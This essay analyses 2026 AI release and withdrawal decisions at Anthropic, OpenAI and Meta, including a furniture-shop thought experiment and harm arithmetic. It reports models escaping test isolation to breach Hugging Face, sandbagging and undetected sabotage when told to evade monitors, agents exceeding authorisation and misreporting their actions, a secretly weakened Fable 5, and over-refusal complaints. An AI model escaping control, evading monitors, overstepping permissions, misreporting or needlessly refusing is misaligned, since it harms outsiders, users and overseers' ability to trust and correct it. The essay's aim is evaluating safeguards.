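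Access returned in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at routine coding and refused basic questions about biology.

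Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported opposing reactions to the order. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, replied in effect that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

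The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a company withdraws a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. Such a scale would be valuable, but regulators shouldn't let the companies alone decide which score requires a withdrawal.

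### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August, when early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach its safety framework's Critical threshold for hacking. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

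By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI identified two dangers to guard against before release: criminals might use Astra for attacks, or Astra might attack something on its own during an innocent task.

OpenAI added protections against both. It trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, especially from accounts it considered risky, and added automatic monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. It released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, and to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers over the following days. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders. The Next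 Web (2026) reported that the public version refuses to write even demonstration attacks, and that business customers can't use Astra until an administrator switches it on.

OpenAI justified the release mostly by comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding security systems during a simulated hacking task | 56% of tests | None |
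| Serious misbehaviour flagged in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as much |

However, OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI stressed that it had asked for deception in these cases. Even so, the results weaken the case for release, because that case relies heavily on evaluations and monitoring.

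The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra was more likely than the two previous models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's clean result, because the two tests used different situations. OpenAI had modelled its test on a known incident, and a model can pass such a test but behave badly in another situation. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its safety report to state that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings.

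OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical. Outsiders had two days between the final rating and the launch, too little time to examine the evidence. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported considerable concern that AI was developing faster than society could adjust, and noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google had also announced updates that week. Astra's limited stage lasted days, whereas vetted organisations had Mythos Preview for two months. However, OpenAI kept Astra's most dangerous abilities restricted after general release, and that restriction matters more than the length of the preview.

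### Models that customers never see

A release gate protects customers from a model that a company is about to sell, but internal deployment usually starts earlier. At the furniture shop, internal deployment would be the safest stage, because only employees would see the assistant's bad drafts. But an AI agent with access to a company's network can harm outsiders before any customer uses it.

In July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI, several models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that was only for internal use. A release gate would never have examined that model, because OpenAI was not deciding whether to release it. The models were also running with reduced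 protections, as models in such tests often do. OpenAI later concluded that the protections on its public products would have prevented the incident.

Warning signs appeared weeks before the breach. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The monitoring worked, but it did not lead to a decision to stop. For an internal gate to work, the company would have to decide beforehand which signs are enough to stop a test.

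OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every case in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

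On September 20 another research model gained internet access during training that was supposed to be offline. The monitors alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. If this alert fell under the 30-minute rule OpenAI announced in August, staff took about five times as long as allowed. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company resumed on October 1 and has since cut off internet access during such training.

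During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, and OpenAI repaired these before resuming. The July pause seems to have been too short or too narrow, since so many weaknesses remained two months after the first incident.

Internal deployment is also much harder for outsiders to audit. Anyone with a subscription can test a released model, but only OpenAI knows what its unreleased models have done. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed another incident from earlier in the year only after Reuters wrote about it. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems and found several weaknesses,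 including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

Since the summer, OpenAI has treated internal deployment more like a release. Versions of Astra had to pass alignment tests and then complete an initial period of restricted use before more employees could use them as programming agents. This makes internal deployment a pilot, with one decision before it starts and another before it expands. The monitor that now checks Astra's work for customers was developed from the internal one.

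Such decisions cost money when they delay a model. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most careful while trying not to fall so far behind that customers leave. Both were preparing to go public, so each had reason to avoid another incident but also to resume training quickly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests

On September 28, while that training was still on hold, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release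 over safety concerns*).

One improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra was that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between persistence and respect for limits. Suppose, for example, that 100 of an agent's 1,000 tasks can't be finished without exceeding its permissions. An agent that respects its limits completes at most 900. One that ignores them could complete all 1,000, so a test that counts finished tasks would favour the worse agent by up to ten percentage points.

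Suppose the furniture shop's assistant is allowed to refund up to £50, and a customer is owed £80. A well-behaved assistant asks a member of staff, who replies the next morning. An overpersistent one makes two refunds of £40 and records only the first. The customer is delighted, the waiting time falls and nobody has to write again, so the shop's main measure improves while its accounts become inaccurate.

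This resembles the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which also did well on the measures that users could see. OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that it was serious. The model failed on conduct, which the capability thresholds in safety frameworks don't measure.

Outsiders could judge the decision more easily if they knew what standard OpenAI had applied. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would expect a carmaker to sell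 a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

The comparison with brakes is partly fair, but a carmaker has to meet a published standard, while OpenAI set its own. It applied that standard eight days after a security incident, when another bad headline would have been especially unwelcome. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and customers lost only an upgrade. A company with nothing else to sell might apply the same standard less strictly.

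### GPT-6.2 Astra follows seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, and that its documents followed users' templates more closely. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking and High for biology, widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

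Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove its cause. That concern applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, because a model could learn to ask permission in the situations it has practised and still overstep elsewhere.

Outsiders can't check this by comparing the two models, because they never received GPT-6.1 Astra. The most convincing evidence would be both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and on new tests not used in training.

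### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI had put another launch on hold indefinitely on March 26, 2026: erotic content in ChatGPT for adults who verified their age. It had announced the feature the previous year, on the principle that it should treat adult users like adults. AFP, citing the Financial Times, reported that some employees doubted whether the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and that investors thought the risk to its reputation was large compared with the likely profit. OpenAI told the newspaper that it first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment.

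That research is a good reason to wait, whatever part the investors played. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users reacted as if they had lost a partner. If OpenAI had launched the feature and then found that it made people more isolated, it would have had to take it away from the users most attached to it. Because OpenAI decided before launch, some people who had been looking forward to the feature were disappointed, but nobody had built a relationship around it.

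An ordinary pilot would have answered only some of the questions. OpenAI could have invited a few thousand adults, checked their identity documents and found out within weeks whether they liked the feature, but not whether they would be lonelier a year later. The pilot also couldn't have shown how many children would get through at full scale, because that would depend on the age check OpenAI used. ChatGPT already had a system that estimates from people's behaviour whether they are over 18. If, hypothetically, ten million users were under 18 and such a system mistook 3% of them for adults, 300,000 minors would have access. OpenAI could measure that error without launching the feature by comparing the system's estimates with the identity documents of volunteers, including teenagers whose parents agree.

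In its public explanation, OpenAI named no result that would revive the adult mode or end it for good. A shelved feature has no users to protest, so it can stay shelved for years. It can also come back quickly when the company needs money. The furniture shop's rule of stating the evidence in advance would help here too, by preventing anyone from quietly reviving the idea once the objectors have left.

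### Meta's image feature and the hidden limit in Fable 5

Meta decided much later in the process. In July 2026 it launched an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let people ask Meta AI for pictures based on photos from public Instagram accounts, including those of strangers. Meta pointed out that users could control whether it drew on their public content, but many people questioned whether users had knowingly agreed. Privacy advocates argued that a control is of little use if most people don't understand it.

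Screenshots spread across Instagram, Threads and X, and Meta removed the feature less than a week after launch. Gulf News reported that Meta called the removal a pause to refine the feature and didn't say whether it would bring it back. Meta had taken 11 years to shut down face recognition on Facebook, but it removed this feature before many people used it regularly, so hardly anyone had a reason to defend it.

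Anthropic had reversed itself even faster on one part of Fable 5. At launch, the model deliberately gave weaker help with building highly capable AI, such as designing the training process for a new model, and didn't tell users. The safety report disclosed this, and AI researchers were furious. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Ball, who called it "shockingly hostile" to reduce performance without telling the user. Anthropic soon changed the limit so that Fable 5 openly refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model.

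A hidden limit is particularly bad for anyone who audits a feature. If the furniture shop's engineers got poor answers, they would look for faults in their instructions or data and might spend weeks repairing something that worked. A visible refusal is annoying, but they would at least know where to look. Anthropic's reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy, but the company kept the restriction, which did not satisfy people who objected to a company limiting what customers may build.

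### What a pilot could have shown

A pilot would have helped in most of these cases, but only if it included the right people and somebody examined the right evidence.

| Case | Who stopped it, and when | What a pilot would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, before launch | Somebody to compare the model's reports with records of its actions |
| Adult mode | OpenAI, before launch | Follow-up over a year or more, and a separate test of the age check |
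| Fable 5's hidden limit | Anthropic, soon after launch | AI researchers who knew about the limit |
| Fable 5 as a whole | US government, after three days | Skilled people trying to defeat the filters |
| Meta's image feature | Meta, within a week | The people whose photos it used |

Meta would have learned far more by testing the feature on the people whose photos it used than on the people making the images. It could have shown 1,000 owners of public accounts an image based on their own photos and asked whether they agreed to it. If even 20% objected, Meta would have heard about 200 objections, and it could have had them within a day. The objection was common, so a small sample of these owners would have been enough. A pilot with 1,000 people who enjoy making images would have been misleading. They would probably have liked the feature, because its drawbacks fell on the strangers whose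 photos they used.

GPT-6.1 Astra would have been difficult to judge from user feedback, because users would have seen completed tasks and reports that everything had gone well. If 5% of tasks involved an unauthorised action and the model mentioned only a fifth of them, users would have known about unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks. A pilot that relied on their complaints would have understated the problem by a factor of five. OpenAI needed staff or automatic monitors to read the logs, which it could do in internal tests without exposing customers to the risk.

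Fable 5 needed at least two kinds of tester. Ordinary subscribers could have revealed how often the filters interrupted harmless work, and paid attackers could have looked for jailbreaks. Anthropic used paid attackers before launch but did not test with ordinary subscribers on a large scale. Neither kind of testing was certain to prevent the government's order, because on June 12 there was no agreement about which jailbreaks are serious.

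### Whether quick withdrawal is a safeguard

Gulf News describes Meta's reversal as part of an industry pattern in which companies release AI products quickly and refine them after seeing the public reaction. On a favourable view, this approach worked, because Meta tried a feature, people objected and Meta dropped it within days, which is better than holding months of meetings about a feature that might have been harmless. No pilot catches every problem, so every company needs to be able to withdraw a product quickly.

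A short calculation shows what speed achieves. Let N be the number of people a faulty feature has harmed by the time the company decides to act. Suppose the feature has u users, harms each with probability r per day, and takes another L days to switch off. The total harm is about

N + r · u · L.

If the feature has 500 million users, harms one in 10,000 of them each day and takes three days to remove, it harms another 150,000 people after the decision to remove it. Removing it in one day would spare 100,000 of them. If the company had first released it to only 1% of those users, the same three days would have harmed 1,500. Quick withdrawal reduces L and staged release reduces u, so a company can benefit from doing both.

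Staged release doesn't automatically reduce N. A company that acts only after 1,000 complaints will wait for that many whether it has a million users or a hundred million, and a smaller release will just take longer to produce them. A pilot helps because somebody is looking for problems and can stop it after the first serious case. Meta's threshold was much higher, since it waited until screenshots had spread across three social networks.

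Quick withdrawal also depends on people noticing the harm. Instagram users could see immediately what the image feature did, but patients could not see that a hospital's software had missed their sepsis, and GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports would have hidden its faults. Withdrawal also can't undo some harm. Meta can switch off its generator, but it can't recall the images that people have already saved and shared.

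Speed can also lead to the wrong decision. Fable 5 went offline within hours of the government's order, and customers could not use it for more than two weeks because of a technique that, according to Anthropic's tests, gave attackers nothing new. If every minor jailbreak led to a withdrawal, businesses couldn't rely on any model, and companies might become reluctant to report weaknesses. A rule for fast withdrawal should therefore define what evidence is enough, as the proposed severity scale is meant to do, and make restricting one ability the default when that would remove the danger.

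Quick withdrawal is a safeguard against harm that is visible, common and reversible, but it is a poor substitute for tests and pilots when the harm is hidden, rare or lasting. A company that relies on it too much will be tempted to skip them. Withdrawal also gets harder with time. Meta could remove its feature after six days with little protest, whereas OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o 15 months after launch and had to restore it. The furniture shop could therefore launch its assistant as a 60-day trial that ends unless someone outside the team that built it approves an extension. Customers would know from the start that it was a trial, and the shop would have to decide while the assistant was still easy to withdraw.
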